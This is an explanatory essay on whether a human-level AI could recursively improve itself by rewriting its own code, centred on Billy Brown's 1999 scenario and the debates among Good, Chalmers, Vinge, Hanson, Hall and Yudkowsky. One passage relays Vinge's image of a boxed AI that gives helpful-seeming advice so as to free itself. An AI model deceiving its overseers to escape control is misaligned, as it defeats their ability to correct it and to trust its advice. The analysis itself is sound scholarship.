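# Self-improvement of a human-level AI program by rewriting its own code, and its limits

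## What it means for a program to improve itself

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at finding the next improvements. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a way machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Many ordinary programs can improve their own code in some small way, but it is much harder to determine whether one improvement will lead to another, and for how long. In February 1999 Billy Brown raised this question on the Extropians mailing list, which was for people interested in radical future technology, by imagining a human-level program that writes AI software.

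### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its best-known form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
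4. Those machines could design better ones again. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Muehlhauser (2012) reports in *AI Risk & Opportunity* that Good had already described the same mechanism in 1959, and that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers".

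An intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design one more intelligent than itself. It is not obvious that a machine could do this just because it designs machines better than people do. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that it could. He reasoned that if people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will be a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can build, including itself.

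Repeating the step requires a further assumption, which Chalmers named the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument. In his example of how it might fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even over endless generations, these gains would compound to only about 21%.

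Good's argument also starts from a machine that is already far above human level, and he said little about how to get there from a machine that only equals a person. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine only as intelligent as a person would not be worth building, because people can already produce human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that for double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent, but he offered no calculation to support this. Brown's thought experiment is about this step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines.

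The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge brought the idea to a wider audience. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and added that minds greater than human would create still greater ones on ever shorter time-scales. He expected this runaway to begin between 2005 and 2030, and called it the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would stop working at that point.

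### Learning, optimising, redesigning and recursion

A compiler is a good test case for self-improvement. It translates the code people write into the instructions a processor runs, and a good one also optimises, finding ways for the translated program to do the same job in fewer steps. Since a compiler is itself a program, an engineer can run it on its own source code.

Suppose the existing copy of a compiler takes 60 seconds to translate some large program, because an older, cruder compiler produced that copy. When it compiles its own source code, it applies its optimisations to itself, and the new copy translates the same large program in 30 seconds. The engineer then uses the new copy to compile the same source code again, which produces a third copy that is identical to the second and equally fast. These numbers are invented, but real compilers follow this pattern. The second copy runs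 faster than the first but applies the same optimisations, so it makes no improvements that the first didn't.

This is optimisation in the narrow sense, which means making an existing part of a program do the same job faster or better. In an AI program, these parts are cognitive modules, each of which supplies one ability, such as planning or writing code. A program might optimise every module and still stop improving, as the compiler does.

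A program can learn without rewriting its own code. A compiler, for example, can record which parts of a program run most often and use the record to decide where to optimise. Its translations get better with experience, but its own code stays the same, including the code that determines what to record and how to use it. Similarly, in much of machine learning, the stored data or numerical settings change while the procedure that changes them stays fixed.

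Redesign means changing the architecture or adding an ability. For the compiler, it might mean adding a new class of optimisation, such as spreading work over several processors. The compiler can then speed itself up once more by compiling itself, after which the gains stop as before. With ordinary compilers, an engineer supplies the new idea. A program that came up with the idea would be redesigning itself, but the improvement need not be recursive, because having one good idea may not make the program better at finding another.

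Self-improvement is recursive only if it also improves the part of the program that finds improvements. Suppose the compiler also contains a search routine that tries unfamiliar sequences of instructions and keeps any that give the same result in less time. When the compiler next compiles itself, the search routine speeds up too, and each new sequence it finds may speed it up again. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues centre their restatement of Good's argument on this feature, with machines that have made themselves smarter going on to spot further opportunities for improvement.

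Even the searching compiler may well stall. It finds the easy sequences early, and the remaining ones take more searching. If each discovery makes the search 5% faster but the next discovery takes 20% more searching, every round lasts about 14% longer than the one before. These are diminishing returns, because each improvement takes more effort than the last for the same gain. If each discovery instead made the search 20% faster and the next took only 5% more searching, every round would be about an eighth shorter. The compiler may also reach a bottleneck, where it finds nothing more without outside help or more hardware. The loop is therefore necessary for an explosion but does not guarantee one.

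### Faster hardware and more efficient software

A program can finish a job sooner because its hardware is faster or because its software is more efficient. Hardware speed is the number of operations the machine performs each second, while software is more efficient when it needs fewer operations for a given job. A compiler that takes 30 seconds would take 15 on a processor twice as fast, with no change to its code. A program that rewrites itself can directly improve only its software efficiency. It depends on factories to make faster chips and on someone to pay for them.

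Chalmers similarly distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion". He traced the argument for a speed explosion to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that the designers are AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, and the next takes six months. The full series adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite value. Chalmers pointed out that physical limits would stop the process short of that. The argument also makes the strong assumption that each doubling takes no more thought than the last.

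A program that becomes more efficient can run faster or in more copies. If it needs half the computing it used to, the same machines can run two copies. Yampolskiy (2015) listed several ways AI systems might suddenly become more numerous or more intelligent, including AI-designed hardware, software self-improvement, and a conceptual breakthrough that lets them run on far less hardware.

Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he clearly thought it would not. The compiler has the same limit, since it produces the same translation at any clock speed. Good had also been wary of relying on speed. He expected computers to have a pulse rate perhaps a million times the brain's,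 but still thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably need vast numbers of components working at once, as the brain does.

### What "human-level" leaves open

Brown's imaginary program, like many in this literature, begins at "human level", a term that is less definite than it looks. Chalmers first used it for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which assumes that one scale of intelligence fits every system. But a compiler is far better than any person at turning code into machine instructions and can do nothing else, so an average of its abilities would mean little.

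A less lopsided AI program might write code better than any engineer but be poor at working out why the code failed. Such a program is not clearly above or below human level. Its self-improvement depends on the abilities it needs to find improvements, and the weakest of those will probably limit how fast it improves.

Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a single scale. It needs some capacity that systems can use to build other systems with more of that capacity, and he suggested programming ability. It also needs the abilities people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, to increase along with that capacity. Whether they do is a separate question for each ability. In this version, the loop could in principle start in a system well below human level overall, although Chalmers thought it far from obvious that such a system would have the necessary capacity.

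### The discussion of 1998

By 1998 Vinge's idea had interested many people but had met little organised criticism. To gather some, Robin Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, invited 34 people to comment for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). They included Good and the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec, but none of these three was among the thirteen who commented. Vinge replied to the comments, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians list, where Brown posted his scenario five months later.

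In the posts of Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson gave two reasons to doubt that faster processors mean faster progress. Human progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years although brains had not become faster, and computers had become much faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers might so far have been too weak to matter, and that in a few decades their total power would dominate that of human brains. Hanson replied that this might give a doubling every two years, but he was not sure that this was fast enough for what Vinge described.

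Vinge ranked a very "hard", or sudden, take-off first. Although he was the best-known advocate of the Singularity, he ranked second the possibility that it would never happen, because people would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. Hanson gave up trying to focus the discussion, and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would follow superhuman minds.

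In the discussion that Hanson organised, the philosopher Max More, co-founder of the Extropy Institute, raised the objection that bears most directly on self-improvement. More was sure that human-level AI would arrive at some point but doubted that superhuman AI would follow at once. He allowed that speeding up a human-level program is probably easy, but the faster program would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get the cooperation of slower minds. He also pointed out that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet pushed themselves to a higher level, and he questioned why a program of the same level should do better. More thought that without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, faster thinking would make no great difference, and enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

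A program with access to its own source code could edit its own design directly, and copy itself overnight to try out a change. People can do neither with their brains, so the comparison with people is fair but incomplete. Chalmers argued that if people produce a human-level AI by programming it directly, the program will probably be improvable in several respects, like almost every program yet written. That is a good reason to expect some early gains, but a much weaker reason to expect them to continue. More could accept that a program might improve quickly for a month and then stop improving.

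### Time to notice and correct a failure

The disagreement matters for catastrophic risk because people mostly make machines safe by trial and error, which takes time. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a slow case in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human level. During that period, people can test and retest the programming and build institutions that promote cooperation. A faster take-off leaves less time for this work, and almost none if superhuman ability arrives within days.

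Yampolskiy observed that a powerful enough system could threaten human survival merely by being indifferent to it. Vinge doubted that locking the system up would delay the danger for long. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that a year of his thought takes about half a minute of their time. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could come up with advice that looks helpful but would incidentally set him free.

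Self-modification can carry faults from one version of a program to the next, even in a compiler. If a compiler has a fault that corrupts the code it produces, and it compiles itself, the fault can pass into the new copy and every later one. Engineers can cope with this because the compiler soon stops changing, so they can take as long as they need to find the error. If a program kept rewriting itself, what they learned from testing one version might no longer hold for the version running a few days later.

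## Billy Brown's code-writing AI, 1999

Brown (1999) developed his scenario in *Intelligence, IE, and SI*, a series of messages to the Extropians list between 27 January and 8 February. IE stands for intelligence enhancement, meaning anything that makes a mind more capable, and SI stands for superintelligence, a mind far beyond any person's. Brown hoped to turn the series into a paper and asked the list for suggestions as he went. The code-writing AI appears in the 8 February post, but the scenario depends on definitions from the earlier posts.

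### Intelligence as the sum of many abilities

Brown assumed that minds arise from computation in physical matter, and that only physical limits such as the speed of light restrict how complex a mind can be. He asked only which problems a program can solve and how well, not whether it is "really" intelligent.

Brown treated intelligence as a collection of abilities, because people solve some kinds of problem well and others badly. He pictured a graph with abilities along the bottom and the level of each on the vertical axis. Intelligence is then the area under the curve, adjusted for how much people care about each ability. A mind is human-equivalent if its area is within the human range, transhuman if it is well beyond that range, and a superintelligence (SI) if it is astronomically large. Even an SI might have little or none of some abilities.

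Suppose there are ten abilities and an ordinary person scores 100 on each, for a total of 1,000. A program that scores 910 on writing code and 10 on each of the other nine has the same total, so it is human-equivalent by Brown's definition. But the person and the program would do very different things with the program's source code, so the total is a poor measure of whether a program can improve itself.

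Hal Finney, who posted as hal@rain.org (1999), suggested a bar chart instead of a curve, since the abilities are probably separate. He saw a bigger problem with the vertical axis. Test designers scale intelligence tests to the range of scores people get, and nobody can score above 100%. He asked what it would mean to have an IQ of 400 rather than 350. A person with pencil and paper can also "remember" a list of any length, which would inflate an IQ score without changing the brain.

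Brown accepted the bar chart. He proposed a separate open-ended test for each ability, weighted by importance, but conceded that the combined score would mean little for a mind whose mix of abilities is unlike a person's. An enhanced human and an AI could both have an IQ of 500 without being equivalent. In the same reply, he described a superintelligence as a mind with at least thousands of times the raw processing power of a human brain. This definition differs from the area under the curve and is less useful here because, under it, a mediocre program would become superintelligent once it ran on a big enough computer.

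### Four routes to a more capable program

In his second post, Brown sorted known problem-solving methods into three groups. A decision-tree search works through possible actions and their consequences, as a chess program does. Data transformation extracts information from a mass of data, for example to recognise a face. A knowledge base stores solutions to past problems. Brown expected faster hardware to help greatly with search and data transformation, but hardly at all with a knowledge base, which is only as useful as the experience it contains.

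Brown then described four ways to make a software mind more capable. The simplest is speed. On faster hardware, unchanged software produces the same thoughts sooner, and with modest changes it can use the extra speed to search further ahead. Brown expected geometric increases in processing power to bring at least linear increases in ability. For example, if a program has ten possible actions at each step, searching one step further ahead takes ten times the work, so a computer 1,000 times faster can search three steps further, and one 1,000,000 times faster can search six.

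Optimisation replaces a program's methods with better ones. A program that has ten possible actions at each step and can examine a million possibilities can look six steps ahead. If it finds a rule of thumb that reliably rules out seven of the ten actions, it can look twelve steps ahead on the same hardware. Brown thought optimisation was potentially much more powerful than speed, and that fairly simple changes often improve performance by several orders of magnitude. But he also called it "self-limiting", because once programmers have applied all the known methods in some area, they have to invent new ones, which takes a great deal of effort and gives erratic results.

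Temporary specialisation means giving most of the computer's power to one ability at a time. Brown compared the benefit to running 10 to 100 times faster. He believed people use most of their brains for the senses and movement, leaving little for abstract thought. Elsewhere in the series he equated 1,000 times a brain's hardware with 100,000 times what people use for abstract thought, which implies that abstract thought uses about 1% of the brain.

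With enough memory, a program could use long thought, spending 1,000 times longer than usual on a problem to reach an answer that would otherwise need faster hardware. This doesn't help with urgent problems, and it does little to speed up self-improvement, since a program that thinks longer about each change makes fewer changes.

Optimisation is the only one of these routes that needs the program to come up with better methods. The others mostly follow from running on a computer, so they give the program an initial advantage but not a series of further gains.

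### The scenario of 8 February

In his post of 8 February, Brown asked how far a human-level program that writes AI software could get. In his first version, the program goes online around 2020 on a computer with about the processing power of a human brain. It can specialise and think for a long time without special effort, and Brown cited Eliezer Yudkowsky for further advantages an AI has over people. The program is therefore better than the best humans at any task it can do, even before it rewrites anything. There may still be many tasks it cannot do, and it might have no social abilities.

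The program starts by optimising each of its cognitive abilities separately. Brown expected substantial gains before it ran out of ideas, since it would effectively be smarter than all but the most brilliant people. It can also improve "horizontally" by learning new skills from the world or the web and finding efficient ways to solve new kinds of problem. Brown noted that it would need real-world experiments to create abilities in unfamiliar areas. He thought the program would have an IQ of "200 - 300" if the process stopped at this point.

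However, the program is now smarter than when it began the first round. Brown thought it should obviously now see better ways of writing AI software, which it could use in another round of optimisation. He thought the program would eventually become an SI if each round added enough intelligence to make the next one possible. Otherwise it would reach a bottleneck and have to wait for faster hardware. He said there was no way to tell which would happen.

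The first round would plausibly help with the second, but it is hard to say how much. If the program plans faster and finds faults more reliably, it will waste less time in the second round, though it may still have no idea for a better kind of AI. The first round is optimisation in the narrow sense, while a better way of writing AI would probably involve redesign. Brown gave no reason to think that gains in one bring equal gains in the other. Chalmers later named that assumption the proportionality thesis.

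### Three speeds of hardware

Brown then imagined that AI proved harder to write than expected. The first human-level program would arrive later, when computers were faster, and so it would improve itself more quickly.

| Hardware speed, relative to a human brain | Arrival of the program | Brown's estimate for the first round | Ten years of work at human speed becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | Around 2020 | Years or decades | 10 years |
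| 1,000 times | A decade or two later | Days | 3.7 days |
| 1,000,000 times | 2050 to 2060 | A few minutes | 5.3 minutes |

The last column is calculated by division. Ten years is about 3,650 days, or 5.3 million minutes, so Brown's estimates are about right if the first round takes a decade at human speed. If it takes thirty years, the two faster computers need 11 days and 16 minutes respectively. The dates also fit the growth in computing at the time, since Brown allowed between one and two decades for a thousandfold increase, which is ten doublings.

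Brown's estimate of "years, or even decades" for the slowest case is harder to reconcile with the rest of the series. If temporary specialisation is like running 10 to 100 times faster, even a program on human-speed hardware could do ten years of a person's work in between five weeks and a year. Brown did not say whether his estimate already allowed for this.

He thought that on hardware 1,000 times faster, the program might still reach a bottleneck, but it would get there sooner and peak at a much higher effective IQ. He found it hard to imagine a bottleneck on hardware 1,000,000 times faster, because the program could use the equivalent of a few hundred thousand human minds to learn new skills and still have most of its processing power left for improving itself.

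Brown also claimed that a program could stall and still be far above human level. He put the difference between "a complete idiot and an absolute genius" at only about 100 IQ points. After its first round, the program on the faster hardware would be at least 100 points above the genius, and later rounds would take it much further before returns diminished. He concluded that people should be wary of predicting what such a program could or could not do.

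This argument is flawed because IQ is a ranking. Test designers set the average at 100 and usually make 15 points equal to one standard deviation, so a score shows where someone stands among other people. If scores followed the bell curve all the way up, about one person in 77 billion would have an IQ of 200, and 77 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive today. An IQ of 300 would not be a meaningful rank in any population. IQ points are also not units of ability, so it makes no sense to say that the gap between the genius and the program is as large as the gap between the idiot and the genius.

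A weaker version of Brown's claim doesn't depend on IQ. The program starts at human level, and there is no obvious reason why its ideas should run out just above that level. Even if its software never improved, people would find it hard to keep up with. The AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall made this point in *Self-improving AI* (2007) about a human-level AI running 1,000 times faster than a person. He estimated that it could complete a college course in ten minutes and produce a person's lifetime intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

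### What faster hardware leaves unchanged

Ten years of work shrinks to 3.7 days only if all of it happens on the processor. Brown acknowledged that network bandwidth and the time needed for physical actions would limit how fast a program could learn. If nine of the ten years are spent thinking and one is spent waiting for experimental results, the work takes a year and three days on hardware 1,000 times faster, and a year and five minutes on hardware 1,000,000 times faster. The second thousandfold increase saves only about three days.

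In January 1999, Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist on the list, pointed out that a company whose AI invented new cancer drugs every minute would still need years to test them before it could sell them (Sandberg, 1999).

Faster hardware helps the program most with optimising existing code, which is the kind of improvement that Brown considered self-limiting. If the program writes a faster search routine, it can test the routine by running it, and the test also runs faster on better hardware. If it is learning a skill in an unfamiliar area, it may need experiments that take just as long on better hardware.

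A faster program may also run out of ideas sooner. If it can think of twenty improvements to its code, it will need another idea once it has tried them all, whether that takes ten years or five minutes. Hanson had made a similar point on the list in 1996, when he described sped-up brains as "just faster brains of the same intelligence" (quoted in Clemmensen, 1996).

Brown could reply that the extra power lets the program search more widely, and so find ideas that a slower one would miss. This works if the program can recognise a good idea when it finds one and doesn't have too many bad ones to get through. Sandberg (1999) raised the second difficulty when he asked Yudkowsky about "combinatorical explosions". If a program writes code by trying every combination of 100 possible instructions, each extra instruction in the code multiplies the number of combinations by 100. Hardware 1,000,000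 times faster would let it search code only three instructions longer in the same time.

Sandberg also noted that if AI arrives late because the software is hard to write, the program will have a hard problem to solve too, probably one that needs many years of work by people with varied skills. The delay gives the program faster hardware, but the difficulty that caused the delay also gives it more work to do. If people needed an extra thirty years because the problem is 1,000 times harder than they expected, a program on hardware 1,000 times faster would be no better off.

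In another message, Sandberg asked how much more effort it takes to make an AI with twice the IQ. It might take half the effort, the same effort, twice the effort or the square of it. If the difficulty grew quadratically, the AI would progress more and more slowly even if it devoted all its resources to the task. Brown's three cases vary the speed of the hardware but don't answer this question, which matters more than hardware speed for whether the rounds of self-improvement continue.

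### The exchange on constant intelligence

On 3 February, Yudkowsky (1999) objected to Brown's description of optimisation as self-limiting. He was then working on what he called a seed AI, a program built to understand and redesign its own code. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, this limit applied only to a mind of constant intelligence, which may eventually run out of ideas if it keeps looking at the same problem. A mind working on how to improve itself may gain new ways of solving problems each time it gets smarter, so it may never run out.

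Yudkowsky had used the same argument against Hanson two months earlier. Hanson had pointed out that average IQ scores had risen steadily over the century without accelerating, and that engineers with better computers had not improved chips at a faster rate. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that neither example involved feedback. Better brains did not improve evolution, which had designed them, and better chips did not improve the brains of the people designing the next ones. But each time a mind became more intelligent, he argued, it would see a different list of possible improvements.

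Yudkowsky's evidence was that a very slight increase in intelligence had overcome most major bottlenecks in human history. He admitted that he knew only about a short range of intelligence around the human level, and that he assumed the pattern held elsewhere because he had no better-supported alternative. He also thought that people had learned from history to find permanent bottlenecks absurd.

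Brown agreed that his remark was about human-level intelligence, and offered a more complicated picture. When a mind of fixed intelligence works on a fixed problem, it makes big gains easily at first, but the effort needed for each further gain rises exponentially until improvement seems impossible. By then it has only exhausted one approach. In a large population of equally intelligent minds, someone eventually finds a completely different way to think about the problem, and a new round of easy gains begins. Brown thought that finding a new approach took insight, not "number-crunching".

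He was less sure that a single self-improving mind would progress in this way. He thought its starting abilities mattered most. A person could spend decades trying to optimise one mental ability and barely improve it, but the task should be much easier for an AI made of explicit algorithms. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no bottleneck would last forever. The remaining question, he thought, was whether the first AIs would have to wait for hardware faster than the human brain.

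Yudkowsky's argument shows that the experience of human engineers doesn't prove a self-improving program will stall, but not that the program will keep improving. Its list of possible improvements can change after each improvement and still get shorter, or the improvements on it can get harder to make. Even a temporary bottleneck would matter, because it would give people more time to correct the program's faults.

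Brown's appeal to insight also weakens his case for fast hardware. If breakthroughs come from a different way of thinking rather than from more calculation, running the same program 1,000,000 times faster may not produce any.

### Brown's earlier argument for a slow take-off

In December 1998, Brown had been much more doubtful about sudden self-improvement. In *Challenge of Design Complexity*, he argued that the more advanced a technology becomes, the more work it takes to improve. He expected progress to come in sharp jumps, separated by lulls that would last until hardware got faster or other technologies caught up.

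The next day, Brown (1998) applied this to a program that keeps improving one narrow ability. Eventually, further improvements will become impractical because another of the program's abilities cannot handle the added complexity. For example, a program might improve its code-writing until it produces designs too complicated for it to debug. It will then have to improve its debugging before better code-writing is of any use. The program in the 8 February scenario partly avoids this problem by improving all its abilities, but the one hardest to improve may still hold back the rest.

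In the same message he said that a program which makes itself 1% smarter learns nothing about how difficult the next 1% will be. It could be 10% harder, or 0.5% harder, or no harder at all, and the only way to find out is to try. He also gave a rough formula for technological progress in a whole society:

Progress per unit of time = (R × P × I) / (T × C)

R is the resources available to each researcher, P is the number of researchers, I is their average intelligence, T is the current level of technology, and C is the time and effort they need to communicate. T is in the denominator because advanced technologies are harder to improve. Brown thought that R and P were growing and C was falling, partly because of technology, so that progress was already speeding up further progress. Intelligence enhancement would make I grow too.

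A single program working alone is one researcher with fixed hardware and nobody to communicate with, so most of the formula drops out and the rate of progress depends on I divided by T. If the program's intelligence doubles while the work becomes twice as hard, it progresses no faster than before. Economists' growth models express the same relationship between ability and difficulty more exactly.

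Hanson (1998) objected that economic data for the past half century showed no acceleration, that many people other than researchers contribute to progress, and that the formula did not account for people solving the easier problems first. He suggested that Brown test his claims in a specific mathematical model.

Brown replied that T already represented the growing difficulty, that he meant "researcher" in a broad sense, and that new inventions do not always show up in economic data. Hanson answered that patent statistics showed deceleration, if anything.

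Brown thought a detailed model was impractical because most of the terms are difficult or impossible to measure. Instead, he assumed that they all change geometrically, and predicted that growth in I would make the rate of progress "explode" over a few dozen cycles of feedback. If I stays constant while R × P grows by 5% a year and T × C by 3%, the rate of progress doubles in 36 years. If I also grows by 10% a year, the rate increases about 62-fold over the same period.

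These invented figures fit Brown's prediction, but they also show why Hanson wanted a model. They assume that T × C keeps growing by 3% a year even when technology is advancing 62 times as fast. Since T is the level of technology, faster progress should also make T grow faster, which would slow progress down. Whether there is an explosion depends on the size of this slowdown, which Brown's assumptions do not determine.

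Brown concluded at the time that a seed AI was unlikely to set off the Singularity, because it could not invent everything it needed on its own unless becoming a superintelligence was very easy. By 7 January 1999 he took the possibility seriously, though he still did not think it the most likely outcome. He listed several conditions for it, including that hardware much faster than the human mind be available before people write the first program with human-level programming skill. His change of mind therefore depended heavily on fast hardware, which does less to resolve the concern about difficulty he had raised in December.

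### Hall's objection: one program among 30,000 researchers

Hall later made a different objection, that one researcher contributes little to a whole field. In the Foresight Institute's 2009 essay *Singularity, part 3*, he estimated that about 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers and that about 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science. By his estimate, about 30,000 people were working to improve AI.

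Hall then assumed that these people improve their models of the mind at the same rate as Moore's law, the long-running exponential growth in computing power for a given price. His figures correspond to growth of about 60% a year, compounded continuously. Dividing that by 30,000 people gives about 0.002% a year for each person. Hall counted a human-level AI as one person, so a program working full time on itself would improve at that rate and take nearly 35,000 years to double its ability. He expected an AI to be able to spend only about 10% of its resources on self-improvement, which would make its progress ten times slower.

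Hall called this "essentially flat", as it would be for one human researcher. He thought the AI would do far better to get a job as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It might get better at designing chips, but Intel would too, so buying them would always be the better choice. He thought this conclusion would hold despite errors in his estimates. If 300 researchers could do the work of the 30,000, a program working full time would still need about 350 years to double its ability.

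Hall defended counting the AI as one person, even though it can read and edit its own code, by arguing that improvements in programming methods soon become tools that human programmers can use too. He also thought the hardest part of programming is designing the overall concept, which takes the full range of mental abilities, so a human-level AI would probably not be enormously better at programming than at other things.

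This objection is strong against Brown's slowest case but much weaker against the others. Suppose that a program running 1,000 times faster than a person does the work of 1,000 researchers. By Hall's figure for each person, it would improve by 2% a year and double its ability in about 35 years. At 1,000,000 times human speed, it would double its ability in less than two weeks. It would match the entire field of 30,000 people at 30,000 times human speed. These figures generously assume that later improvements are no harder than earlier ones and that nothing has to wait for experiments. They still show that Hall's result depends on the program running at about human speed.

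Copying a program has a similar effect. Hall imagined the 30,000 researchers resigning and their salaries being used to rent computers for 30,000 copies of an AI that can do their jobs. The same money buys more computing each year, and the copies make their own software more efficient. Hall assumed that both improvements happen at the rate of Moore's law, so the effective workforce would more than triple every year. After ten years, it would be equivalent to about 5 billion people.

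Hall regarded this as an upper bound, because most technologies improve exponentially at first and then level off, and the parts of a computer that improve more slowly limit the rest. He also didn't expect the researchers to give up their salaries. Even so, he thought a large population of AIs could grow very fast, but that one human-level program working alone could not.

But 30,000 copies may achieve less than 30,000 different researchers. Hall argued in 2007 that one mind, however fast and long-lived, might get stuck in its ways of thinking, whereas a scientific community can try many ways until one fits. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He concluded that unlimited self-improvement would need a community of AIs at the level of research scientists.

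Brown's answer to Yudkowsky relied on a population in the same way, since he expected one of its many members to find the new approach. Identical copies would start with the same habits of thought and might all miss the same idea. The program could make its copies different, but it would then need a reliable way to tell which differences were improvements.

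## Yudkowsky's seed AI and Hanson's objection, 1998 to 2002

Brown said there was no way to tell whether each round of self-improvement would make the next one possible. Five months earlier, in *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) had tried to work out what the answer depends on, in reply to Max More's doubts about a quick step from human-level to superhuman AI. He called More's objection the best anyone had raised, because it concerned how AI works and so had an answer. He presented his own answer as a set of educated guesses.

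### Intelligence, efficiency and power

In Yudkowsky's model, a program's intelligence depends on its power, which is the computing available to it, and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets out of a given amount of power. A more intelligent program is better at optimising its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent still. Power stays fixed or capped until the computer industry produces faster machines or the program becomes intelligent enough to help design them.

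He described the loop in words, but a small calculation shows how it behaves. As an invented example, suppose programmers make a program 10 points more intelligent on some scale, and each gain in intelligence leads, through better code, to another gain k times as large.

| k | Successive gains | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10, 1, 0.1, ... | 11.1 |
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, ... | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10, 9, 8.1, ... | 100 |
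| 1 | 10, 10, 10, ... | No limit |
| 1.2 | 10, 12, 14.4, ... | No limit |

When k is below 1, the total is the first gain divided by (1 − k).

Yudkowsky called an AI "bottlenecked" when extra intelligence brings almost no extra efficiency, so that k is close to zero. At the Transcend Point, each increment of intelligence brings enough efficiency to produce another at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. The Singularity Point comes later, when extra intelligence also brings more power, for example because the program can improve circuit designs. He left open whether the process would then continue forever, reach infinity in a finite time or die out far above human level.

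Many outcomes are possible between a bottleneck and the Transcend Point. With k at 0.9, the program never takes off, but it still gains ten times what its programmers gave it. The model also doesn't include time. If k is 1.01 and each round takes a month, the monthly gain takes almost six years to double. A program could therefore pass the Transcend Point and still improve slowly enough for people to follow its progress.

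Yudkowsky thought a program would need some minimum amount of computing power to take off, and that limited power could cause a stall at almost any point. A stalled program might get past the stall by running much wider searches at a tenth of its usual speed, which is like having ten times the power. He doubted this would be enough if the cause of the stall lay deep in the program's architecture.

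He also considered how efficient the first version's code would be. It might be so clumsy that even a crude, almost unconscious AI needs a hundred times the power of a human brain. If the AI later becomes as efficient as the brain, it will need only 1% of the computer to match its old intelligence, leaving the rest for further gains. Or the code might be efficient enough to reach human-level ability on a tenth of the brain's power. That program might have no power to spare and be no better at optimising than its creators, so it could stay at human level through two or three more doublings of computing power. He put the upper limit on this period at ten years.

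Clumsy code therefore leads to the more sudden take-off, much as a late arrival does in Brown's scenario. Sandberg's point about late arrivals also applies. If the code is clumsy because nobody knows a better method, the program has to invent one before it can use the spare power.

### The bottleneck at architecture

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to stall when it had optimised its existing parts but did not yet understand its own architecture. At that stage it could speed up its modules, including the one that does the optimising, but could not redesign itself or add abilities. He saw a precedent in EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that rewrote its own rules of thumb but could not program new domains.

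Yudkowsky thought that once a program understood its own architecture, it could write new abilities, dramatically improve the old ones or design a better AI. He guessed that gaining this understanding would be the last bottleneck, though he attached "no great force" to the claim. He forecast that progress would stall somewhere below human level, then take a "sharp snap upwards" that would quickly pass human level and end only when the program was intelligent enough to build new technology fast.

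He thought a stall at human level was less likely because a program with all the human abilities would also have a computer's abilities. His example combined the world chess champion Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him. The combined player could wonder how to get a queen to some square, then automatically examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. A programmer with similar advantages would be far better than the people who wrote the AI.

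But Yudkowsky also offered an argument for More's side. All humans have roughly the same intelligence, he noted, which might mean that there is a universal bottleneck at that level. He replied that people do not wire their own brains. Genes direct that process, which is far less intelligent than a person and is not correspondingly smarter in smarter people. So even if that process stalls at the human level, a program that rewrites itself might not stall there.

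In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) also argued that it would be an astonishing coincidence if the limits on all possible minds lay at the human level. Humans find themselves at that level because they are the first species intelligent enough to discuss the question. This is a good argument against a fixed limit at human level, but a program could stall nearby for another reason. Its human programmers may run out of ideas at about the point where the program becomes as capable as they are. Yudkowsky's 1998 example of a program no more efficient than its creators could make it is a stall of this kind.

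### A module for perceiving code

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted to give an AI a "codic cortex", a module that would perceive code as directly as people perceive shapes. People recognise shapes without effort because the brain's visual cortex turns patterns of light into edges, surfaces and objects. No part of the brain does this for code, so programmers have to read it line by line and work out what each line should do. Yudkowsky compared a programmer to a blind person painting a picture pixel by pixel.

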